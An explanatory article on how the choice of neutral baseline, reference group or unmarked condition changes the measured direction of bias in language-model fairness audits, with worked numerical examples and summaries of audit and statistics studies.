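# How the choice of neutral baseline changes the measured direction of model bias

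## What a baseline is and how it gives a bias score its sign

Language models now help people sort job applications, loan requests and patients. Researchers who test these models for bias usually report a bias score, which measures how much better or worse a model treats one group of people compared with a baseline, or reference condition. A positive score means the model favours the group relative to the baseline, and a negative score means it penalises the group. The sign therefore gives the measured direction of bias, which depends on the baseline as well as the model.

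Suppose an employer has a model screen a batch of applications. The model accepts 50% of them when they carry typically White names, 53% when the same applications carry Black names, 56% with Asian names, and 58% with no name. The bias score for Black names is then +3 percentage points if the baseline is White names, 0 if it is the average of the three named groups (53%), -3 if it is Asian names, and -5 if it is the nameless applications.

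| Names on the applications | Acceptance rate | Score against White names | Score against the three-group average | Score against Asian names | Score against no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 0 | -3 | -6 | -8 |
| Black | 53% | +3 | 0 | -3 | -5 |
| Asian | 56% | +6 | +3 | 0 | -2 |

Every entry comes from one subtraction, the result for the group minus the result in the baseline:

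$$b_g = r_g - r_0$$

Moving the baseline from $r_0$ to a new value $r_0'$ adds the same amount, $r_0 - r_0'$, to every group's score. For instance, changing the baseline from White names to no name subtracts 8 points from each row. This shift can change the sign and size of each score, but the gaps between groups stay the same because the baseline cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In all four columns, Black-named applicants score 3 points higher than White-named ones, and the order of the groups is the same.

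The sign of a group's bias score flips between two baselines exactly when the group's result lies between them. The results for Black names (53%) and Asian names (56%) both lie between the baselines of 50% and 58%, so both signs flip. Flips are therefore most likely when the groups' results are close together compared with the distance between the candidate baselines.

Some baselines also fix part of the result in advance. A group that serves as the reference always scores 0. Scores measured from a plain average of the groups always sum to 0, so if one group scores above 0, another must score below it. An average of the named groups cannot reveal that a model rates everyone with a name lower, which is what the last column shows.

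Real ratings show the same reversal. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked chatbots to score fictitious résumés from 1 to 100. The résumés differed only in name and email address, and a control copy was marked "Name Redacted". On a résumé for a human-resources job, the fast version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored Black male names 5.3 points below the control and White male names 14.9 points below it. So the model penalised Black men relative to no name but favoured them by 9.6 points relative to White men. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite on that résumé, scoring Black male names 3.5 points above the control and 0.9 below White male names, though a gap of 0.9 could easily be noise.

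### How an audit produces the numbers

Most of these figures come from correspondence audits. Researchers originally used this design to test human employers. They sent out fictitious applications that were identical except for the name, then counted the replies. To test a language model, they put the application in a prompt. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) started with twelve name-free profiles in each of three fields (hiring, lending and emergency medicine) and put 40 names on every profile, which made 480 applications per field. Any two versions of a profile that differ only in the attribute under study form a counterfactual pair. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) was a larger audit, with 24,024 pairs of Black-named and White-named candidates, four for each of 6,006 real job postings.

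In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) presented each medical case under eight identities, four races by two sexes, and used the White man as the baseline for the other seven. They could just as well have used any of the other identities as the baseline with the same model responses.

They also matched each comparison on the case and on the sampling seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, to reduce noise. The invented example ignores this noise. With 1,000 separate applications per group, a difference between 50% and 53% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a score of +3 would be weak evidence of a real difference.

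What the auditor subtracts depends on the answer the model gives. Yes-or-no answers yield an acceptance rate, the share of applications that get a yes. A rating is a mark on a scale, such as 1 to 5. A third measure, log-odds, uses the probability that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it answers:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.73 has log-odds of about 1. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used this scale for 70 kinds of decision, such as whether a firm should hire a promising but inexperienced accountant. They varied the person's age, race and gender and measured every score relative to the score for a 60-year-old white man. They also kept only questions where "yes" was clearly good for the person described,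 because otherwise a positive score could mean more visas granted in one question and more accounts suspended in another.

On the log-odds scale, the four rates in the example become 0, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.32. The score for Black names is then +0.12 against White names, -0.12 against Asian names and -0.20 against no name. The signs are the same as before because log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, which keeps the rates in the same order.

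When the baseline is an average across groups, the sign of a bias score can depend on the scale. For example, if three groups have rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, the middle group is exactly at the average in percentage points, but its log-odds are 0.17 below the average of the three log-odds. Anyone who measures from an average therefore has to say which scale it was taken on.

### Three families of fairness metrics

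Many published scores combine the groups' results into a single number. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that 22 of the 26 metrics they selected belong to three families. Each family needs a scoring function, which here is the acceptance rate $r$, and a comparison function $d$, which here is the absolute difference.

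Pairwise comparison metrics average the difference over all $N$ pairs of groups:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d(r_i, r_j)$$

In the example, the three gaps are 3, 6 and 3 points, so their average is 4. Multi-group comparison metrics compare all the groups at once. One of them subtracts the lowest score from the highest, which gives 6. Neither calculation uses a baseline, and neither result shows which group the model favours. A signed difference between two groups does have a direction, but one of the groups then serves as the baseline.

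Background comparison metrics measure each group's distance from a background, which is a baseline under another name:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d(r_0, r_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups. The average distance is 5 points when the background is the nameless applications and 2 points when it is the three-group average. Czarnowska and colleagues say the choice of background depends on the question. All the examples together can serve as background for testing whether a group departs from the model's general performance. A privileged group can serve for testing whether disadvantaged groups fare differently from it, and the original, unaltered text for testing whether changing the identity changes the result. They also recommend reporting each group separately, since a single average can hide a large effect on one of them.

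Several metrics in their catalogue compare each group with everyone outside it. Each group then has a different baseline, so the rule about constant gaps no longer holds. Compared with the average of the other two groups, White names score -4.5, Black names 0 and Asian names +4.5. The gap between White and Asian names grows from 6 points to 9, but the order of the groups stays the same.

Only two of the fifteen metrics that Czarnowska and colleagues ran had a sign. Those two showed that a sentiment model rated sentences mentioning cisgender people as less positive than sentences about other gender groups. The unsigned metrics could show that the groups differed, but not in which direction.

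Signed bias scores can cancel out when averaged. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of which requests to shift power a model refuses, counts the prompts refused only in the altered condition ($b$) and those refused only in the reference condition ($c$), and defines signed bias as $(b-c)/(b+c)$. If $b$ is 6 and $c$ is 2, the score is +0.5, and swapping the two conditions makes it -0.5. A positive score means the model refuses more often in the altered condition, which is worse for the person asking. If one model scores +0.5 and another -0.5, their mean is 0 even though both are biased.

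### Where baselines come from

Researchers take their baselines from several places:

- One demographic group can serve as the reference group for all the others, as White men do in many audits.
- An unmarked condition leaves the attribute out, like the application with no name.
- A placebo edit changes wording that should not matter, which gives a measure of how far any change at all moves the model.
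- When a model ranks or picks candidates, each person's result depends on the rivals in the list and on the cut-off for success.
- An external norm comes from outside the model, for example equal shares for every group, labour statistics or a balance between political camps.
- Attribution methods, which divide credit for an output among the features of the input, start from a baseline input.
- Ablation replaces the activity of one part of a neural network with another value, and the part's measured contribution depends on that value.

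Public-health statisticians face the same choice. In *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (2022), Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor of the World Health Organization list the best-performing subgroup, the average and a fixed target as possible reference points. They warn that different summary measures can lead to different conclusions about the size and direction of an inequality.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

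A "neutral" baseline can mean at least four things. It can be the rate for applications with no name, which is 58%, or the average rate, which is 53%. It can be the point where the model gives yes and no equal probability, which is 50%. It can also mean a fair rate, which requires an outside standard. If a panel of recruiters judged 55% of these applications good enough, and the employer accepted that as the fair rate, the baseline would be 55%. Subtracting each of these baselines in order from the 53% rate for Black-named applicants gives scores of -5, 0, +3 and -2.

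Researchers working on attribution already disagree about which of the first three meanings to use. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, describe the usual practice of setting every input to zero to represent missing information. If the data have been rescaled so that each feature averages zero, this baseline is also the average input. They prefer an input that puts the model's output exactly at the user's decision threshold. That threshold was 0.5 in their experiments, but a cautious lender might refuse credit at a much lower risk of default, so the undecided point depends on the lender's policy. They also use the term "fair baselines", which refers to even treatment of input features, not fairness between people.

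An acceptance rate of 50% does not show that a model is undecided, either. A model that is certain about every application and accepts half of them has the same rate as one that chooses at random. Choosing at random is also not fair in any useful sense. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) uses the term "vacuous neutrality" for models that get low bias scores by guessing, abstaining or always choosing the same option. Webster found an example in the fast version of xAI's Grok 3. Its average scores for the finance and human-resources résumés were the same with any group's names as with no names, so its bias score was 0 whichever of these was the baseline. But it barely distinguished between candidates for a human-resources job, giving 92 to the matching résumé, 92 to a call-centre manager's and 89 to a finance manager's.

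Fairness is even harder to reduce to one number when the output is prose. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which assesses political neutrality, argues that no single scalar definition is adequate and applies a different standard to each type of prompt, based on interviews with experts. Under those standards, a model stays neutral when it argues one side at the user's request and departs from neutrality if it refuses.

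## Using one group as the reference for the others

Many audits measure every group against one chosen group, usually White people, men or White men. Social scientists did this long before language models existed, because regression, their standard tool for relating an outcome to several characteristics at once, needs a reference point.

A regression with a single characteristic describes the average outcome of group $m$ as

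$$\bar{y}_m = a + b_m$$

Here the intercept $a$ is common to all groups, and $b_m$ is the group's own coefficient. The acceptance rates from the earlier example (50% for White names, 53% for Black names and 56% for Asian names) give three equations with four unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit equally well. The usual solution is to set one group's coefficient to zero. That group becomes the reference category, or omitted category, and has no row in the results table. The choice of reference changes the coefficients but not the predicted rates. With White names as the reference, the intercept is 50 and the coefficients are +3 for Black names and +6 for Asian names. With Asian names as the reference, the intercept is 56 and the coefficients are -3 for Black names and -6 for White names.

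In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) examined which groups social scientists used as the reference in several years of tables from two leading journals, *American Sociological Review* and *Demography*. Of 132 tables with a US race variable, 92% had a reference group that included White people. Of 230 tables with a gender variable, 76% used men. Only about half of the race tables and a fifth of the gender tables named the reference group. When a table had a row for "female" and no further explanation, Johfre and Freese had to assume that the reference was male.

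They accept that the choice makes no difference to the fitted results, but argue that it affects how readers interpret them. Making the dominant group the standard can suggest that everyone else deviates from normal. They cite an experiment in which telling people that girls are as good as boys at maths strengthened the stereotype, because the sentence made boys the standard. The experiment did not test regression tables, so applying its result to them is an inference. They also argue that the choice limits which comparisons readers can assess. From a table that uses White names as the reference, a reader can work out the 3-point difference between Black and Asian names, but usually not its standard error, which also depends on how the errors in the two coefficients are related. Published tables rarely include that information, so comparisons between two disadvantaged groups tend to lack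 a measure of uncertainty.

Johfre and Freese recommend using a reference group when one category is a natural starting point, such as the control group in an experiment. For categories without one, such as race and sex, they suggest picking the group with the lowest result, because positive numbers are easier to read. This would be a poor rule for a bias audit, because every other group would get a positive score and the table would seem to show only favouritism.

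### Comparing each group with the average or with everyone else

Johfre and Freese also describe two ways of doing without a reference category. A mean contrast is a group's result minus the overall mean, with each group weighted by its share of the sample. A binary contrast is the group's result minus the mean of everyone outside the group. If group $m$ makes up a share $p_m$ of the sample, the two are related by

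$$\text{binary contrast} = \frac{\text{mean contrast}}{1-p_m}$$

Comparing a group with the average of all groups gives a smaller difference than comparing it with the average of the other groups, because the first average includes the group itself. These two differences always have the same sign, but either can differ in sign from the difference between the group and a single reference group.

*Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors* (Freese and Johfre, 2022) gives an example of this from the General Social Survey, in which American adults place themselves on a ten-point scale of social standing.

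| Group | Against Latino respondents | Against the overall mean | Against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.411 | +0.083 | +0.252 |
| Other | +0.269 | -0.058 | -0.061 |
| Black | +0.268 | -0.059 | -0.070 |
| Latino | 0 | -0.327 | -0.378 |

Black respondents placed themselves clearly above Latino respondents but slightly below the average. The difference from the average could be chance (p = 0.10), so the data are only weak evidence that the sign reverses. The White score triples between the last two columns because White people made up about two-thirds of the sample and pulled the overall mean towards their own mean.

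The choice of outcome also mattered. Freese and Johfre found that the odds of choosing one of the top three steps of the scale were 14% higher for Black respondents than for everyone else, even though Black respondents' average standing was, if anything, lower.

In an audit of a language model, the auditor decides how many applications each group gets, which can change the overall mean and each group's score without changing how the model treats any application. With equal numbers, the mean in the example is 53% and Black names score 0. If 80% of the applications had White names and 10% each had Black and Asian names, the mean would be 50.9% and Black names would score +2.1. If 80% had Asian names and 10% each had White and Black names, the mean would be 55.1% and Black names would score -2.1.

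### Reference groups in tests of language models

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues brought the regression approach to language models with DiscrimEval, a test that compared every score with that of a 60-year-old White man. The ages ranged from 20 to 100, so 60 was the midpoint. Relative to this man, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-White people and was less favourable to people older than 60.

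Claude 2.0 is long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have continued to use the design. A later re-analysis replaced the reference man with harmless rewordings of the prompt, while other studies kept a similar reference. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, adapted the questions for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and added Dutch, Moroccan and Turkish backgrounds. They chose a 65-year-old European-American man as the reference so that they could compare their results with earlier work.

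The first column of numbers below gives their log-odds coefficients for GPT-4o when English prompts signalled the person's background only through a name. The other two columns are calculated from these by subtraction.

| Background | Against European-American | Against Moroccan | Against the six-group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| European-American | 0 | -0.206 | -0.114 |
| Turkish | +0.069 | -0.137 | -0.045 |
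| Mexican | +0.120 | -0.086 | +0.006 |
| Dutch | +0.134 | -0.072 | +0.020 |
| African-American | +0.157 | -0.049 | +0.043 |
| Moroccan | +0.206 | 0 | +0.092 |

GPT-4o seems to favour every other background when European-Americans are the reference, and to penalise every other background when Moroccans are. Both descriptions are correct. Huijzer and Chen report significance only for comparisons with European-Americans, so their table doesn't show whether the gap of 0.072 between Dutch and Moroccan names is more than noise. Johfre and Freese describe this problem with standard errors.

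### When the effect of one attribute depends on another

So far, a new reference group has shifted all the scores by the same amount. With two attributes, it can also change the apparent effect of an attribute whose own reference group stays the same. Suppose a model gives applicants these average scores:

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Black | 54 | 52 | -2 |

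The effect of being a woman depends on race, which statisticians call an interaction. A regression with White men as the reference gives

$$\text{score} = 50 + 6\,(\text{woman}) + 4\,(\text{Black}) - 8\,(\text{woman and Black})$$

Each term in brackets equals 1 if the description fits the applicant and 0 if it does not. If Black is the reference race instead, the same four scores give

$$\text{score} = 54 - 2\,(\text{woman}) - 4\,(\text{White}) + 8\,(\text{woman and White})$$

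Men are the reference for gender in both equations, but the coefficient for "woman" changes from +6 to -2 because it applies only to women of the reference race, which differs between the equations. Someone who reads the coefficient as the effect of being a woman in general will conclude from the first equation that the model favours women and from the second that it disfavours them.

To get the result for Black women from the first equation, a reader has to combine four numbers: 50 + 6 + 4 - 8 = 52. Johfre and Freese point out that when White men are the reference, results are hardest to extract for people who belong to both disadvantaged groups.

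Leaving the interaction out of the regression removes the dependence on the reference race but hides the difference between races. With equal numbers in each cell, the coefficient for "woman" becomes +2, the average of +6 and -2, which is true of neither race. This average also depends on the mix of applicants. If a quarter of applicants of each gender were White and the rest Black, it would be 0. Tamkin and colleagues state that they left out interactions between race and gender, so their score for women is an average of this kind.

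Political scientists had the same problem with conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented profiles, such as political candidates, whose features vary at random. The usual measure is the average change in support when a feature replaces a baseline feature, for example when a candidate is a teacher instead of a lawyer. Researchers often compare this effect between groups of respondents to find out which group likes the feature more. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) showed in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that these comparisons can have "arbitrary sign, size, and significance" because they depend on the baseline feature.

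Suppose two groups of voters rate candidates from 0 to 100:

| | Lawyer | Teacher | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City voters | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Rural voters | 30 | 50 | 60 |

With lawyers as the baseline, the effect of being a teacher is +15 among city voters and +20 among rural voters, so rural voters seem to like teachers more than city voters do. With farmers as the baseline, the effects are +5 and -10, so rural voters seem to like teachers less. The actual ratings of teachers are 55 among city voters and 50 among rural voters. Much of the difference between the two groups' measured effects comes from their opinions of lawyers and farmers.

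Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting marginal means, the average ratings of all profiles with a given feature. These need no baseline, and a reader can see that rural voters rate teachers 5 points lower. To test whether two groups of respondents differ, they recommend a single test that covers every version of the feature. Its result is the same whichever category is the reference.

The same applies when comparing two language models, with the models in place of the city and rural voters and demographic groups in place of the occupations. If the first model's score for Black names relative to White names is higher than the second's, the first model may treat Black names better or White names worse. The acceptance rates for each group would show which, although they still average over everything else in the applications, including the mix of men and women.

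### When the groups have different qualifications

Correspondence audits give every group the same applications, but real applicants differ in experience and education. A gap between groups of real applicants may partly reflect those differences. Economists often use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to divide such a gap into a part explained by differences in qualifications and an unexplained remainder. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version of this method in 1973. Many researchers treat the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination, but Jann (2008) points out in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* that it also includes the effect of any relevant difference the researcher didn't measure.

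Suppose hourly pay depends on years of experience, $x$. Members of group A earn $10 + 2x$ and have 6 years of experience on average, so their average pay is 22. Members of group B earn $14 + x$ and have 2 years on average, so their average pay is 16. To find how much of the gap of 6 comes from group A's 4 extra years of experience, the researcher has to put a value on a year, and the two groups' pay formulas give different values.

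| Value of a year of experience | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as in group A | 8 | -2 |
| 1, as in group B | 4 | +2 |

With A's value, experience explains more than the whole gap, and the remainder suggests that the employer favours B. With B's value, the remainder suggests that the employer favours A.

The two pay formulas explain how both can be true. The difference between them is

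$$(10 + 2x) - (14 + x) = x - 4$$

A's formula therefore pays less than B's for anyone with under 4 years of experience, and more for anyone with over 4. Each group earns 2 more on average under its own formula. The average member of B, with 2 years, earns 16 but would earn 14 under A's formula, and the average member of A, with 6 years, earns 22 but would earn 20 under B's. The unexplained part changes sign because the formulas cross between 2 and 6 years, much as a bias score changes sign when the group's result lies between two baselines.

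Jann explains that using the men's formula as the standard assumes the employer pays men fairly and underpays women, while using the women's formula assumes it pays women fairly and overpays men. Often neither assumption is safe, so some economists average the two groups' coefficients. In the example, this values a year at 1.5, which gives an explained part of 6 and an unexplained part of 0. Others weight the average by group size, so the result depends on the makeup of the workforce. If A made up three-quarters of the workforce, the unexplained part would be -1.

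Another option is to estimate one pay formula from both groups together. Jann warns that this can count some discrimination as explained. If men are better educated and the employer also underpays women, a formula that leaves out sex will attribute part of that underpayment to education. Including sex as a variable when estimating the formula corrects this.

When researchers break the unexplained part down by characteristic, the share they assign to a characteristic such as occupation depends on which category they omit. Measuring each occupation against the average of all occupations removes this dependence, but Jann notes that researchers must still decide whether to weight that average by the size of each occupation.

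The choice of formula often changes little. In Jann's example from a Swiss labour survey, men's average log wage was 0.173 higher than women's, a gap of about 19%. Differences in education, experience and time with the employer explain 0.085 of the 0.173 when weighted by their effect on women's wages, and 0.091 when weighted by their effect on men's. Either way, about half of the gap is unexplained and favours men.

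Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how often the choice of reference group reverses a conclusion. They formed 139 overlapping or separate subsets of intensive-care patient records and split the difference in death rates between men and women in each into an explained and an unexplained part. With ordinary linear regression, one of these parts changed sign in 27 subsets when the reference group was switched. More flexible methods produced more reversals, up to 76 with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level.

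In one case, the death rate among patients with a moderately raised heart rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, men's condition on admission explained 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference, it explained -0.7 points, as if the men had arrived slightly healthier. The second figure was not significantly different from zero, so the safest reading is that an apparently solid explanation disappeared when the reference changed.

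Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the results for both references and are wary of averaging them. The pay example supports their view, because the average of -2 and +2 is 0, which makes the employer appear to treat the groups alike even though it uses two different formulas.

Giving both groups identical applications avoids this problem, because the auditor doesn't have to put a value on differences in qualifications. The auditor still has to decide how strong the applications should be. If a model scored applicants with the two formulas above, an auditor using applications with 2 years of experience would find that it favours B by 2 points, and one using applications with 6 years would find that it favours A by 2 points.

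### Ratios to the most selected group

Some legal tests let the results determine the reference group. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before they use automated tools to screen candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

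For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The ratio resembles the one in the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. That rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The New York law sets no minimum ratio.

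In the running example, Asian names have the highest acceptance rate, so the impact ratios are 0.89 for White names, 0.95 for Black names and 1 for Asian names. All three would pass the four-fifths rule. The most selected group always scores 1, so the ratio can only show how far other groups fall below it. Black names are accepted more often than White names, but their ratio of 0.95 still shows a shortfall relative to Asian names.

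The reference can also change from one audit to the next. Suppose that a year later the rate for Asian names falls to 51% while the others stay the same. Black names now have the highest rate and become the reference, so their ratio rises to 1 and the ratio for White names rises from 0.89 to 0.94. Both groups appear to have gained, although the model selects them at the same rates as before.

The result also depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. If the four scores in the interaction example were selection rates, with equal numbers of applicants in each cell, White and Black applicants would both have a rate of 53% and an impact ratio of 1. Splitting each race by sex would make White women the reference, at 56%, and give White men a ratio of 0.89.

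Small samples push the ratios down, because the highest group's rate is partly due to chance. Suppose a tool treats everyone the same, selecting people at random from four groups of 100 with a 50% chance each. The highest of the four rates will typically be about 55% and the lowest about 45%. The lowest group's ratio is then about 0.81, close to failing the four-fifths rule.

### A reversal that does not come from the baseline

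The direction of bias can also change because the models really differ. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a large résumé audit, gave the same pairs of applications to fourteen models and always subtracted the callback rate for Black names from the rate for White names. A callback means the model answered "yes" to inviting the candidate to a phone screening.

| Model | Developer | Release | White minus Black, in percentage points |
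|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | July 2024 | -0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | July 2024 | -3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | November 2024 | -0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | March 2026 | -0.14 |

GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. For Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers were 1,460 and 2,183. Subtracting the counts in the other order would reverse the sign for each model, but the two signs would still be opposite. The reference group, job postings and instructions were the same for both models, so the difference in direction comes from the models.

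None of the thirteen models released after 2023 significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a correction for testing multiple models. In the gender comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

The evidence that the reversal came with a new generation of models is weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. The drop from +2.12 to -3.01 is also between models from two different companies. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from +2.12 to -0.61 and then to -0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that developers' later training to make models behave well pushed the models away from favouring White names, but they did not test this.

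The sizes of the gaps are also harder to compare than their signs. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of all candidates and Llama-3.1-8B only 42%. Llama's gap is larger in percentage points but smaller in log-odds, at about 0.12 compared with 0.26 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The impact ratios are about 0.93 for White names with Llama and 0.98 for Black names with GPT-3.5-turbo, so both models would easily pass the four-fifths rule. But because GPT-3.5-turbo rejected so few candidates, its 2-point gap meant rejecting Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

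## Leaving the attribute out: why an unmarked person is not a neutral one

An auditor who does not want to make any group the standard can use a baseline that leaves the attribute out. In the running example, the auditor would compare each group's acceptance rate with the model's 58% acceptance rate for applications with no name. These applications give no sign of race, but they may not be neutral, because readers who don't know someone's race or sex often assume one, and a language model trained on human writing may do the same.

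Linguists study such assumptions under the heading of markedness. Writers tend to state a characteristic only when it departs from what they take as the default. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) explains that American texts often specify that a chief executive is female but rarely that one is male, so "CEO" alone suggests a man. Similarly, "a president" tends to suggest a White president because writers mention race more often when a person is not White.

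The default also depends on the setting. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback on school essays, extends the idea to academic performance, motivation and learning needs. In that setting, a "student" with no further description is presumably one who meets the school's expectations.

Some researchers use "unmarked" differently. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares an "unmarked group" of White men with marked groups such as Asian women, but it names the White men explicitly, so they are a reference group rather than a condition with the attribute left out.

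The best evidence that generic words lean towards one group comes from large collections of text. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used word embeddings built from web pages containing more than 630 billion words, mostly in English. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the words appear in nearly the same contexts and close to 0 when their contexts are unrelated. For example, "scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 to "researcher" and 0.036 to "instead".

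Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people, such as "person" and "somebody", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. On average, the words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women by 0.017, a medium effect by the usual standards in psychology (d = 0.465). Personality traits and verbs that describe people were also closer to the words for men, though by less. Words for women were closer to traits stereotypical of women than to those stereotypical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both. A male default would produce this pattern, because writers would associate men with anything that people in general are or do.

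The result held with a different type of embedding, in a collection of biomedical texts, and after Bailey and colleagues removed words such as "he" that writers sometimes use for a person of either sex. Words for men were not significantly more common than words for women, so word frequency does not explain the result. Still, the result is a modest average tendency in how people use words, and it does not show what default a current language model applies to a particular résumé.

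There is a simple way to check whether a model could be filling in the missing attribute. If it is, its result in the unmarked condition should be roughly a weighted average of its results for the people it might be assuming:

$$r_0 = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the weight the model puts on group $g$, and the weights add up to 1. A model that put all its weight on White applicants would have $r_0 = r_{\text{White}}$, so the nameless applications would work like a White reference group. A model that spread its weight across groups would have an $r_0$ between the lowest and highest $r_g$.

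In the running example, no weighted average of 50%, 53% and 56% can equal 58%, so either the model assumes a group that the auditor did not test, or the absence of a name itself has an effect. In Webster's résumé test, Gemini 2.5 scored résumés with White men's names much lower than those with the name redacted, so it was evidently not treating the redacted name as a White man's.

### When naming the default group causes errors

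If writers rarely state that someone is White, a test sentence that does so may look odd to a model. Kohankhaki and colleagues think this has distorted many bias measurements. They used three sets of template sentences with a gap for a racial label:

- The Amazon set has positive, neutral and negative sentences about things like heritage, culture and stereotypes.
- NS-Prompts has job descriptions from Wikipedia, such as what a cartoonist does, with a racial label added before the job title. All of them are neutral.
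- The Regard set has short statements that put a person in a good, bad or neutral light.

They filled the gap with labels for six groups (American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White) and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For their main measure, they took the share of a group's positive or neutral sentences that a model misclassified as negative, then subtracted the mean share over the six groups. A positive score suggests that the model is biased against the group. They calculated a matching score for sentences misclassified as positive, where a negative score suggests the same bias.

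On the Amazon sentences, most models misclassified text marked "White" as negative significantly more often than average, and all models misclassified it as positive less often. On the job descriptions, several models did not misclassify sentences about White people as negative more often than average, but every model was less likely to misclassify them as positive. The Regard results showed the same pattern for many models, with smaller gaps. Because Kohankhaki and colleagues had trained the models to classify sentiment, they repeated the Amazon test on four models using only prompts. The pattern was similar, though noisier.

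Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute the apparent bias against White people in these scores to the test. Writers usually write "cartoonist" when the cartoonist is White, so "White cartoonist" is unlike most of the models' training text, and unfamiliar text may cause more mistakes. They point out that the OpenAI researchers who introduced GPT-3 in 2020 gave a similar explanation when the model's text was less positive about people described as White than about people of other races. Those researchers suggested that text with no specified race better reflected how GPT-3 portrays White people.

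An error of this kind also affects the scores of the other groups. If the word "White" adds 6 percentage points to a model's error rate for reasons unrelated to bias, the mean over six groups rises by 1 point. Measured against that mean, White people's score is 5 points too high and every other group's is 1 point too low. If White people were the reference group instead, every other group's score would be 6 points too low, and the model would seem to favour all of them.

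Kohankhaki and colleagues acknowledge that markedness is only a hypothesis. In its favour, they cite studies that did not find this pattern when people's groups were identified from records or self-description instead of a label added to the text. But in their own results, several models also misread sentences about African Americans as negative more often than average, by amounts that closely tracked the gaps for White people. Unfamiliar wording is a poor explanation for those errors, because writers often mention that someone is Black. Another possibility is that "Black" and "White" both appear often in writing about racial conflict and pick up negative associations from it.

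All six of their conditions name a race, so they never test the same sentence with no racial label, which would be the most direct way to check whether unfamiliar wording causes the mistakes. If it does, models should make fewer mistakes on "a cartoonist" than on "a White cartoonist", and more mistakes on phrases to which they assign lower probability. "A right-handed cartoonist" should also cause mistakes, because writers rarely mention right-handedness. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding training text that corrects for markedness, and checking whether the gap then shrinks would be another test.

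The problem may have shrunk. The average difference between the groups most and least often misread as negative was 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2.0 for the newer Llama-3-8B. Both were base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Recent assistants respond to racial labels differently. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant reported the colour of a second chip, and the model had to rate that participant's reliability from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because a report of red is then equally likely with either urn. Arnold and colleagues describe this answer as declining to assess the reporter.

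The models declined in 13% of sessions when the prompt mentioned only "another participant", 17% when it described a White elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described a Black one. They often said they were not using race or age in the assessment.

On average, describing the reporter in any way raised the rate, so the undescribed reporter was not simply a stand-in for one of the described ones. Adding a description seems to have its own effect, but that effect is small next to the 60-point gap between the two boys. Markedness cannot explain this gap because the prompt describes both boys. Arnold and colleagues attribute the gap to training that discourages models from using protected attributes such as race.

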